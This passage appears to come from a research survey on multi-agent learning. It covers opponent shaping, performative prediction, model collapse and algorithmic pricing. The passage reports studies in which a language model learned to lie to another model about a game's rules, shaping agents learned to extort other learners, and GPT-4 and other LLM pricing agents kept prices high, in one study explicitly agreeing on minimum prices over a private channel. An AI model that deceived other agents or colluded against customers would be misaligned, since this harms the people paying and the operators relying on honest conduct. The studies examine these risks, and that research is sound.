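Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on two repeated games, 50 times each. The agents chose their moves based only on the previous round. In matching pennies, 98.8% of LOLA agents reached the equilibrium, compared with none of the ordinary learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round and LOLA agents −1.06. Most LOLA agents learned *tit for tat*, cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move.

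When a LOLA agent faced an ordinary learner, it earned −1.28 and the learner earned −1.54, both better than two ordinary learners did against each other. These results used exact gradients and the other agent's true parameters. In a harder game about collecting coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents with the true parameters picked up were their own colour, which indicates cooperation. When the agents had to estimate the parameters from observed actions, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected if they collected coins indiscriminately.

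LOLA is also inconsistent, because each of two LOLA agents assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this arrogance, since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. It also notes that LOLA can move agents away from a stable solution they had already found. COLA makes the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor to LOLA, stable opponent shaping, which blends LOLA with a more cautious rule that has convergence guarantees.

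Model-free opponent shaping, or M-FOS, drops the formula for the other agent's learning step. It treats a long series of episodes as one large game. The other agent updates its policy between episodes, and the M-FOS agent learns by trial and error which behaviour steers those updates in its own favour. The M-FOS agent can therefore plan over many updates instead of one.

### Shaping language models

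*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. Both agents were copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and each answered with one token per round. The ordinary learner updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and its prompt contained a running count of past outcomes. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

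| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner that faced the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the *stag hunt*, both agents do best if they hunt a stag together, but either can safely hunt a hare alone. The shaper helped both agents in this game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper taught the learner to cooperate while the shaper itself defected. The learner could have guaranteed itself a payoff of 1 per round by always defecting, so it had probably almost stopped trying to defect. A learner that kept exploring might be harder to exploit. The experiment covers only one small model and games with two actions.

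Larger models can be exploited too. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which two agents divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and the agents can exchange messages before claiming coins. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, steadily gained while the larger model lost out. The smaller model sometimes lied about the rules that decided who valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted the lies.

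When two such models trained together in the ordinary way, they learned to claim everything and earned 27.5 points each per round, out of a possible 50. Piche and colleagues then used *Advantage Alignment*, a form of opponent shaping that needs no second derivatives. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average from the same situation. The method adds to agent 1's advantage at time t a term proportional to

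A²(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A¹(k), summed over earlier times k

If agent 1 has recently done well, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that also benefit agent 2. If agent 1 has done badly, training reinforces actions that harm agent 2, so the agents learn a kind of reciprocity. When two agents trained this way played each other, each earned 41.6. Against greedy agents they lost only slightly, earning 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0, and a new agent trained to beat them learned to cooperate instead. But two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model family, Olmo 3, broke down.

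In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without any special shaping rule. The models played half their training games with another learner and half with opponents that had random fixed policies. Because they didn't know which kind of opponent they had, they learned to identify it and adapt within a game, without any change to their weights.

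This made the agents exploitable. A new agent trained against a fixed copy of one learned to extort it, manipulating it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two of these extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated, so exploitation was a stage on the way to cooperation. But agents ended up defecting if they knew from the start whom they were playing, or if they trained only with another learner, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the mix of training partners.

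### What a shaper needs to know

The early methods would be hard to use between companies, because they need information that competitors rarely share. Later methods need less.

| Method | What it uses about the other agent |
|---|---|
| LOLA | its payoffs, an assumed learning rule, and its parameters or an estimate of them |
| M-FOS | its current policy, in simple repeated games |
| Advantage Alignment | its advantages, but only during training |
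| Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper | counts of past joint actions |
| DUOS | its observed actions |

DUOS is the newest of these. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to act as a learning rule. After each match, the network uses the agent's own experience and payoffs to change the agent's policy. It was trained over many simulated lifetimes, most often against copies of itself and ordinary learners. DUOS therefore gets from training much of the knowledge that LOLA needs during play, and it may do worse against kinds of learners that were not in its training.

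In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and an ordinary learner each cooperated in about half the rounds at first. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. To test whether DUOS was shaping the learner, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how DUOS's policy changed over time. When paired with a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

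Shaping did not carry over to the more complex coin game, where DUOS learned like an ordinary agent. Lee and colleagues think the form of the rule was too limited there because it could only rescale ordinary learning steps.

Methods that exploit ordinary learners can also do badly against one another. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and both do worst if neither swerves. M-FOS and a successor called SHAPER kept going straight, and DUOS did not yield to them, so their games against DUOS mostly ended in crashes. M-FOS and SHAPER also scored lowest when they played copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because both had trained only against ordinary learners, which give way.

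## Predictive models that shape one another's data

The learners in the last section chose actions in games. A model that only makes forecasts can also affect other agents if people act on its forecasts. Suppose a navigation app shows a side road as the fastest way home from a concert, and so many drivers take it that the road fills up and the forecast turns out wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce *performative prediction*, in which deploying a model changes the data it predicts.

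Several apps usually forecast travel times on the same roads. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* that travel times then depend on all the forecasts together. When one company changes its model, it also changes the data the others use to retrain theirs. Banks can affect one another in the same way. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) describe in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* how, if one bank tightens its loan rules, more applicants turn to other banks and change the data there.

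### Stable and optimal forecasts

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of the data once that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the framework in 2020, distinguished two things one might want from a model. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data that it produces:

θ_S minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S)

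Retraining a stable model on its own data gives the same model again. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

θ_O minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

Suppose an app forecasts that driving a road will take θ minutes. Longer forecasts keep drivers away, so the average trip takes 45 − θ/2 minutes. A forecast of 30 is stable because trips then average 30 minutes. Suppose also that trip times have a variance of 25 at that forecast, and that each extra minute in the forecast lowers the variance by 9 because an emptier road is more predictable. A forecast of 32 then minimizes the average squared error, lowering it from 25 to 16, even though the average trip takes only 29 minutes. If the company retrained on the resulting data, it would change the forecast to 29, and after further rounds the forecast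 would settle at 30.

Stability is easier to check than optimality, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, because it requires data from only one deployed model. Confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing how the data would respond to every alternative. But stability does not guarantee quality. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that in the worst case a stable model can have the highest loss of any model.

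Several models are at a stable point when each is the best model for the data that all the deployed models produce together. A stable point generally differs from a Nash equilibrium, where each company also accounts for how its own model changes the data.

### Several apps on one road

Suppose n apps forecast the travel time y on the same road, and

y = θ₀ − Σ λ_i θ_i

Here θ_i is app i's forecast, and λ_i is its influence, the number of minutes by which trips get shorter for each extra minute in that forecast. θ₀ is the travel time if every app forecast zero. After each round, every company retrains its model fully, so its next forecast equals the latest travel time. From then on all the apps make the same forecast θ, and

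θ(t+1) = θ₀ − L θ(t)

where L is the sum of the λ_i. The stable forecast is θ₀/(1 + L), and each round multiplies any deviation from it by −L. The table shows forecasts that start 10 minutes above the stable one, with λ = 0.3 for every app.

| Apps | Factor per round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | −0.9 | 10 | −9 | 8.1 | −7.3 | 6.6 | −5.9 |
| Four | −1.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 | −24.9 |

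The forecasts slowly converge with three apps, but adding a fourth makes them swing more and more widely, much as the water level did with one controller too many.

The companies can prevent this by retraining only partially, so that each forecast moves a fraction a of the way to the latest travel time. The factor is then 1 − a(1 + L), and the forecasts converge as long as L is below 2/a − 1. With a = 0.5, the limit on L rises from 1 to 3, which allows nine apps instead of three. With a = 0.1, it rises to 19, which allows 63. Four apps with a = 0.5 have a factor of −0.1, so their forecasts converge far faster than those of three apps that retrain fully.

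Partial retraining works here because a longer forecast makes trips shorter. Other forecasts push the outcome in the direction they predict. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a bank charges higher interest to customers who seem likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. If the outcome were θ₀ + Lθ with L above 1, the factor would be 1 + a(L − 1). This is above 1 for every positive a, so partial retraining would slow the divergence without stopping it.

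### General conditions for convergence

Narang and colleagues proved a condition that covers many other kinds of models and data. It uses three numbers:

- α measures how sharply the losses curve around their minimum, which limits how far the best model moves when the data change;
- β_i measures how strongly the gradient of model i's loss responds to a change in the data;
- γ_i measures how far model i's data shift when any of the models change.

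If ρ = √(Σ (β_i γ_i / α)²) is less than 1, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of full retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most ρ. When all the apps have the same influence, ρ equals L, so the condition is tight.

The condition can be too strict when influences are unequal. Three apps with influences of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 have L = 0.9 and therefore converge, even though their ρ is 1.24. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) avoids this by tracking which models affect which. In its matrix Γ, the entry Γ_ij describes how far a change in model j can move the best choice for model i. Full retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius for the three apps is 0.9. In a ring of ten models where each affects only the next, with a strength of 0.9, the spectral radius is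 also 0.9, but ρ is 2.8.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also constructed noisy systems with a spectral radius just above 1 in which every learner that relies on local information does badly, with losses that grow in proportion to time, at least over a limited period. These systems are a worst case, and others above the threshold can still converge. For example, the four apps have a spectral radius of 1.2, and partial retraining is enough to stabilise them.

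Companies often adjust a model by gradient steps instead of refitting it completely. For one step size, Narang and colleagues proved convergence only for ρ below about 0.29. With smaller steps, any ρ below 1 is enough, although the noise in finite samples then leaves some error.

### Chaos at a fixed learning rate

In the linear example, forecasts that fail to converge grow without limit. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies models whose parameters must stay within bounds. Each model predicts an outcome from several features and divides a total weight of 1 among them. The true weights are again θ₀ − Σ λ_i θ_i, now with one entry per feature. In each round, a model multiplies every weight by e^(−ηg), where g is the gradient of its squared error with respect to that weight and η is the learning rate, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

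Piliouras and Yu proved, under some technical conditions, that for any given total influence L, the models converge to a stable point if their learning rates are small enough. In this setting, that point is also optimal. But for any fixed learning rate, however small, adding models makes the system chaotic once L is large enough. Their proof of this second result covers models with two features and a common learning rate.

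Chaos here means *Li–Yorke chaos*. There is an uncountably infinite set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close to each other again and again, yet also keep separating by a distance that doesn't shrink to zero. The proof considers models that all start alike, so that a single number p, the weight on the first feature, describes them all:

p(t+1) = p(t) / [p(t) + (1 − p(t)) e^(u(p(t) − v))]

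The stable weight is v, and u is proportional to η(1 + L). For large L, some path rises in its first step but is below its starting point after the third. Such a path implies a cycle of length three, and Li and Yorke showed in 1975 that such a cycle implies chaos.

One of the simulations used η = 0.05 and L = 14, which gives v = 0.7 and u = 15. The table shows how p changes from two nearby starting points.

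| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First start | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Second start | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

At this learning rate, nearby paths stop converging to the stable weight when L passes about 8.5. Lowering the learning rate η to 0.02 would make the models converge again at L = 14, but only until new models raised L to about 23.

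The theorem doesn't establish how common the chaotic starting points are, so they could be rare. But the simulations suggest that chaos is easy to run into, since it appeared from an ordinary starting point and persisted when the models had only noisy estimates of the gradient.

### Stable on average

Farina and Perdomo obtained a guarantee that holds for any number of models, however strong their influence. It applies when every company uses a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss in the long run is no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. After T rounds, the companies pick one past round at random and all deploy their models from that round. This mixture is stable, up to an error no larger than the highest average regret of any company. Given the data that the mixture produces, no company could noticeably lower its average loss by using one fixed model instead.

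The proof uses the fact that a company's loss in any round differs from its expected loss only by sampling noise. This noise averages out, leaving only the company's regret, which is small by assumption. The theorem requires losses to be bounded but sets no conditions on how people respond to the forecasts, so it covers responses that change abruptly.

A mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. In an example from the original 2020 paper, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past data gives forecasts of 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, approaching 1/2. A constant forecast of 1/2 would not be stable, because the outcome would then always be 1. But over the whole history, half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so 1/2 is the best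 forecast for that data.

The forecasts in this example happen to settle, but the theorem doesn't promise that. Suppose the outcome that model 1 has to predict is θ₁ − θ₂, and the outcome for model 2 is θ₂ + θ₁. If both retrain on all their past data, which is a no-regret method for squared error, then

θ₁(t+1) = θ₁(t) − θ₂(t)/t, θ₂(t+1) = θ₂(t) + θ₁(t)/t

This is the xy game from the last section with steps that shrink over time. The only stable pair is θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. The models circle it forever without getting closer, and each lap takes about 535 times as many rounds as the one before. Neither model would have done noticeably better by making the same forecast every round, so the mixture of all the pairs they have deployed is stable, even though the pair deployed in any given round is not.

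Companies that wanted to use the mixture would also have to coordinate, because the guarantee applies to their joint history. If each picked a past round independently, they could end up with a combination of models that never occurred.

The result is compatible with the chaos theorem because Piliouras and Yu keep the learning rate fixed, whereas Farina and Perdomo use no-regret guarantees that, for gradient methods, require the rate to shrink. As in Q-learning, a shrinking rate is a drawback if the roads themselves change.

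### Models trained on one another's output

Generative models produce text and images that can become training data for other models. Sometimes developers do this on purpose. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, give the example of Orca, a language model that its developers fine-tuned on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also happens when a company collects text from the web and can't tell which parts a model wrote. Different kinds of models can also train on each other's output, like the text and image models in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025).

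The first studies, from 2023 and 2024, mostly looked at a single model trained on its own output. When each generation learned only from the one before, quality fell until the output was useless, a failure researchers called *model collapse*. Rare content disappears first. If a phrase occurs in one document out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the phrase can't pass it on to later generations.

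Errors also accumulate. Suppose the first model estimates an average from a batch of real data, and each later model estimates it from batches of the same size that earlier models generated. The table compares the later models' expected squared error with the first model's.

| Training data | Generation 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 2 | 3 | 6 | 16 | no limit |
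| Half original data, half the previous model's output | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Original data and all output so far | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.64 |

In the first row, every generation adds a new sampling error to those it inherits. In the second, the original data pull each estimate halfway back to the first model's, so old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive. The original data also restore any rare phrase that the last sample missed. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) treats this retraining loop as a case of performative prediction and reports that its results on language models agree with earlier findings that real data stabilise it.

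Training on synthetic data can also help when there are several models. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), Vu, Reeves and Wenger fine-tuned three copies of a small language model, OPT-350m, one on school mathematics questions and the other two on different kinds of science questions. The models then trained for 15 generations on a mixture of original data and output from all three. When half the data was synthetic, the models improved on one another's tasks. One model's loss on another's task fell from about 3 to about 2, which matched the model that had specialised in it. But the three also became more alike. The paper's theory predicts that errors grow with every generation when models train on synthetic data alone, as in the first row of the table.

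The differences between models shrink because each learns partly from the other's output. Suppose one model's real data have an average of 0 and another's have an average of 10, and each trains half on its own real data and half on the other's output. Their averages settle at 3.3 and 6.7, so two thirds of the difference is gone, even though both models still have all their original data. Wei and colleagues derived a bound on the remaining differences for networks of any shape. Their condition for stability, much like that of Mahrous and Di Pietro, depends on how much synthetic data each model uses and on the loops through which that data returns. Their experiments with simple artificial data and small images agreed with the theory.

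Differences between models may slow the decline. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) retrained groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 language models ten times on their collective output. The models in a group started as identical copies, and each was fine-tuned on its own share of a fixed amount of data. It reports that diversity across the models reduced the collapse.

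Models that train on real data can still collapse if they also learn from other models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models as points in a network, with an arrow wherever one trains on another's output. They call a source stable if it never changes, such as a fixed supply of real data or a model that no longer updates. For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, they proved that a model collapses if no stable source reaches it, even indirectly, or if it learns from such a model, directly or through others. Collapse here means that a model's error, compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data, grows without limit.

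A model can therefore collapse even if most of its data is real, because it also learns from a model that has drifted. Collapse may take a very long time. In the simple case of estimating an average, a model that takes 10% of its data from a collapsing model inherits only 1% of that model's squared error. Conversely, a model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if all of that data ultimately comes from stable sources.

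Adding a single connection to a network of models can make all of them collapse. In one network that Wu and colleagues analyse, four models learn from a fifth that never updates, and one of the four also trains on real data. None of them collapses, but if the fifth model starts to retrain on the output of one of the others, all five collapse, including the one that trains on real data.

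## Algorithms that set and read the same prices

The forecasts in the last section affected one another because people acted on them. Online sellers' pricing programs can affect one another directly, because a price posted by one program can be read by a rival's. If two programs each set prices in response to the other's, they form a feedback loop even if no customer buys anything.

### A book for 23 million dollars

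In April 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for the out-of-print book *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen watched the page for more than a week and worked out the two sellers' pricing rules.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If p is bordeebook's price after each round, then

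p(t+1) = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × p(t) ≈ 1.268 p(t)

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at that rate bring it almost exactly to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

If the rival's price stayed fixed, either rule would change its seller's price once and then hold it there. With the rival at $100, profnath would have moved to $99.83 and bordeebook to $127.06. When each seller follows the other, each round of updates multiplies prices by the product of the two factors, so prices grow if that product is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Two sellers that both used profnath's rule once a day would halve their prices about every 204 days.

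A price limit in either program would have ended the spiral. If bordeebook's program had been limited to $200, its price would have stopped there and profnath's would have settled at $199.66. Eisen noted that neither program had such a check.

Both rules made some commercial sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have a copy and planned to buy one from another seller if a customer ordered it, so it needed a margin. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was back up to $237.19 four days later.

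### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have many more participants, and their trading programs respond within fractions of a second. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of it in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that no news could explain the swing. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back above $39 a minute later.

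Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gave their explanation that September in a report listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. In New York time, the main events were these:

1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
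2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. In the same three minutes they traded nearly 140,000, many of them with one another.
3. The sell program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.
4. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

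Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, describes the third step as positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same change. A simple model shows how strong it could be. Suppose other business accounts for V contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands m times within a minute, including the original sale. If the program sells s(t) contracts in minute t, then

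s(t+1) = 0.09 [V + m s(t)]

The gain is 0.09m. If each contract changes hands once, the program's sales settle at about 0.10V. If each changes hands eight times, they settle at 0.32V. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, sales grow every minute until the program runs out of contracts. The model ignores prices, but it illustrates why volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb, since traders who pass the same contracts around increase volume without adding lasting demand.

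During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange then set a new starting price by auction. The five-second pause would have lowered a one-minute volume count by only about a twelfth, so it probably did little to slow the sell program. More likely, it interrupted the cycle of falling prices and further sales long enough for buyers to return.

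### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected to the focus on one seller. That seller made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The small share is still consistent with the feedback that the regulators described, because a program that aims for 9% of the previous minute's volume will fall short of 9% when volume is rising quickly. But the sales made while the market was rising suggest that it could absorb the program's selling once enough buyers were present.

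The crash did not require unusual behavior from high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues compared their trading with that of the previous three days and found that the relationship between their holdings and price changes stayed the same as prices fell. High-frequency traders and slower intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen add another possible cause. Traders normally keep prices in different markets in line by buying in one and selling in another. If this broke down, the seller had to rely on the buyers in a single market.

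In 2015, US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who used *spoofing*, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that changed its orders more than 81,000 times that day. These orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders on the E-mini until Sarao cancelled them at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest fall began.

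Aldrich and colleagues analysed every order to the millisecond and concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and imbalances among such orders were almost unrelated to later price changes. The large sale in an already unsettled market explained the data better. Still, they could not rule out that some programs withdrew because they detected such imbalances.

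They also questioned whether the pause caused the recovery. Price reports for a large index fund had been increasingly delayed since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The labeling started so soon after the pause that their effects are hard to separate. The delay may also have been only a symptom of heavy trading. Nobody can rerun that afternoon without one of the suspected causes to test its effect.

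### Sellers that learn to charge more

Researchers have used simulated markets, which they can rerun, to study whether pricing programs learn to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the sellers were independent Q-learners, each rewarded with its own profit.

In the basic version, two sellers choose one of 15 prices at the same moment. Each remembers both prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. Both have a cost of 1 per unit, and seller i sells

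q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p_1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_2)/0.25) + 1)

at a profit of (p_i − 1) q_i. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. If the sellers met only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47, for a profit of 0.223 each. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 from each.

Calvano and colleagues measured where profits fell between these two levels:

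Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Δ is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. The learners reached a Δ of about 0.85, or a profit of roughly 0.32 each. No one had told them to cooperate, and they could not send messages. With three or four sellers, prices were lower but still well above the competitive level.

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for a scheme in which sellers reward one another for high prices and punish price cuts, so high prices alone don't prove it. Punishment matters because it can make a price cut unprofitable. Under the demand formula, if both sellers charge the monopoly price, one of them can raise its profit from 0.337 to 0.412 for one period by cutting its price to about 1.66. But if the cut leads to even one period at the Nash price, the seller loses 0.114, more than the 0.075 it gained.

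Calvano and colleagues looked for such a scheme by letting the programs finish learning and then forcing one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, which the programs had learned by trial and error.

### Was it punishment?

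One objection is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that their programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, although prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change an hour, 200,000 periods would take about 23 years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then compete against rivals it had not trained with. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices.

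A deeper objection is that the programs may simply have failed to discover that undercutting pays. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. If it tried a low price while its rival was also charging little, it may keep a poor estimate of that price long after the rival's price has risen. Several studies point this way:

- Agents that also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged reached competitive prices, at least when they cared only about immediate profit.
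- With enough random exploration, Q-learners no longer kept prices high.
- Simpler learners that had no means of punishing anyone also reached high prices.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting, and calls such collusion "spurious".

Calvano and colleagues replied in a later paper that the collusion in their own simulations was genuine. They pointed to the programs' response to price cuts, and to the fact that the outcome depended on how much weight the programs gave to future profits. One would expect this if punishment sustained the collusion, because punishment can deter only a seller that gives weight to future profits.

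In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested this interpretation on 1,024 pairs of sellers trained in the same simulated market. They stopped all learning before the tests, so any response had to come from the policies the sellers already had.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for one period | The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to the earlier pattern in 1,006 |
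| Force one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, and prices then returned in the same way |
| Calculate the profit from that one-period cut | It lost money in 92% of pairs |
| Calculate the best possible departure from a seller's learned policy | It raised profit by 17.5% on average |
| Pair each seller with one from another training run | The price measure fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |

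The price measure in the last row works like Δ, but with prices in place of profits.

The original pattern is therefore real, but it doesn't show that the programs deter undercutting. In 914 pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices from all 225 states, so high prices would have returned after any disturbance. A seller that planned several periods ahead could nearly always have earned more. Prices stayed high because neither program had found the more profitable policy.

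The response to a price increase is weaker evidence, because a punishment scheme may respond to any departure from the agreed price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge this. They also don't dispute that about half of the original study's sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium along the path the sellers actually followed.

The result with new partners agrees with an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which Δ fell from 85% to about 20% when trained sellers met unfamiliar rivals. Those sellers were still learning, and they partly recovered after tens of thousands of further periods. One group of researchers reduced the drop by letting each seller remember only its own last price. Customers pay the high prices whether or not punishment sustains them, but the distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Changing a seller's rivals from time to time might disrupt Q-learners that are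 used to one partner, but not sellers that use a general strategy with any rival.

### Language models as sellers

The objection about slow learning doesn't apply to language models, because they can set sensible prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into nearly the same simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent could look up both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, as well as notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or say that the rival was also a program.

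Prices rose well above the Nash level with both prompts tested, each in 21 runs. The first prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. The second reminded the agent that a lower price usually sells more, and prices were considerably lower than with the first. Agents with the first prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more, so the difference came from what the wording emphasised.

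Fish and colleagues tested whether concern about a price war kept prices up by returning to early periods of these runs and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its own notes. This is good evidence that such a concern can raise prices. It is less clear how much it raised them in the original runs, where only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, mostly as something to avoid.

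The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase, with the effect fading over several periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. The tests on Q-learners are a reason for caution, because a similar response in those tests usually made a one-period price cut unprofitable, but a seller could still gain from a better-planned departure. The high prices themselves have held up well, and also appeared with GPT-5.2 and when the two sellers used different kinds of pricing agents.

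Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model agents did this in a simulation where they chose how much of each of several products to supply instead of setting prices.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. All had a wholesale cost of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they colluded. In the first round one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

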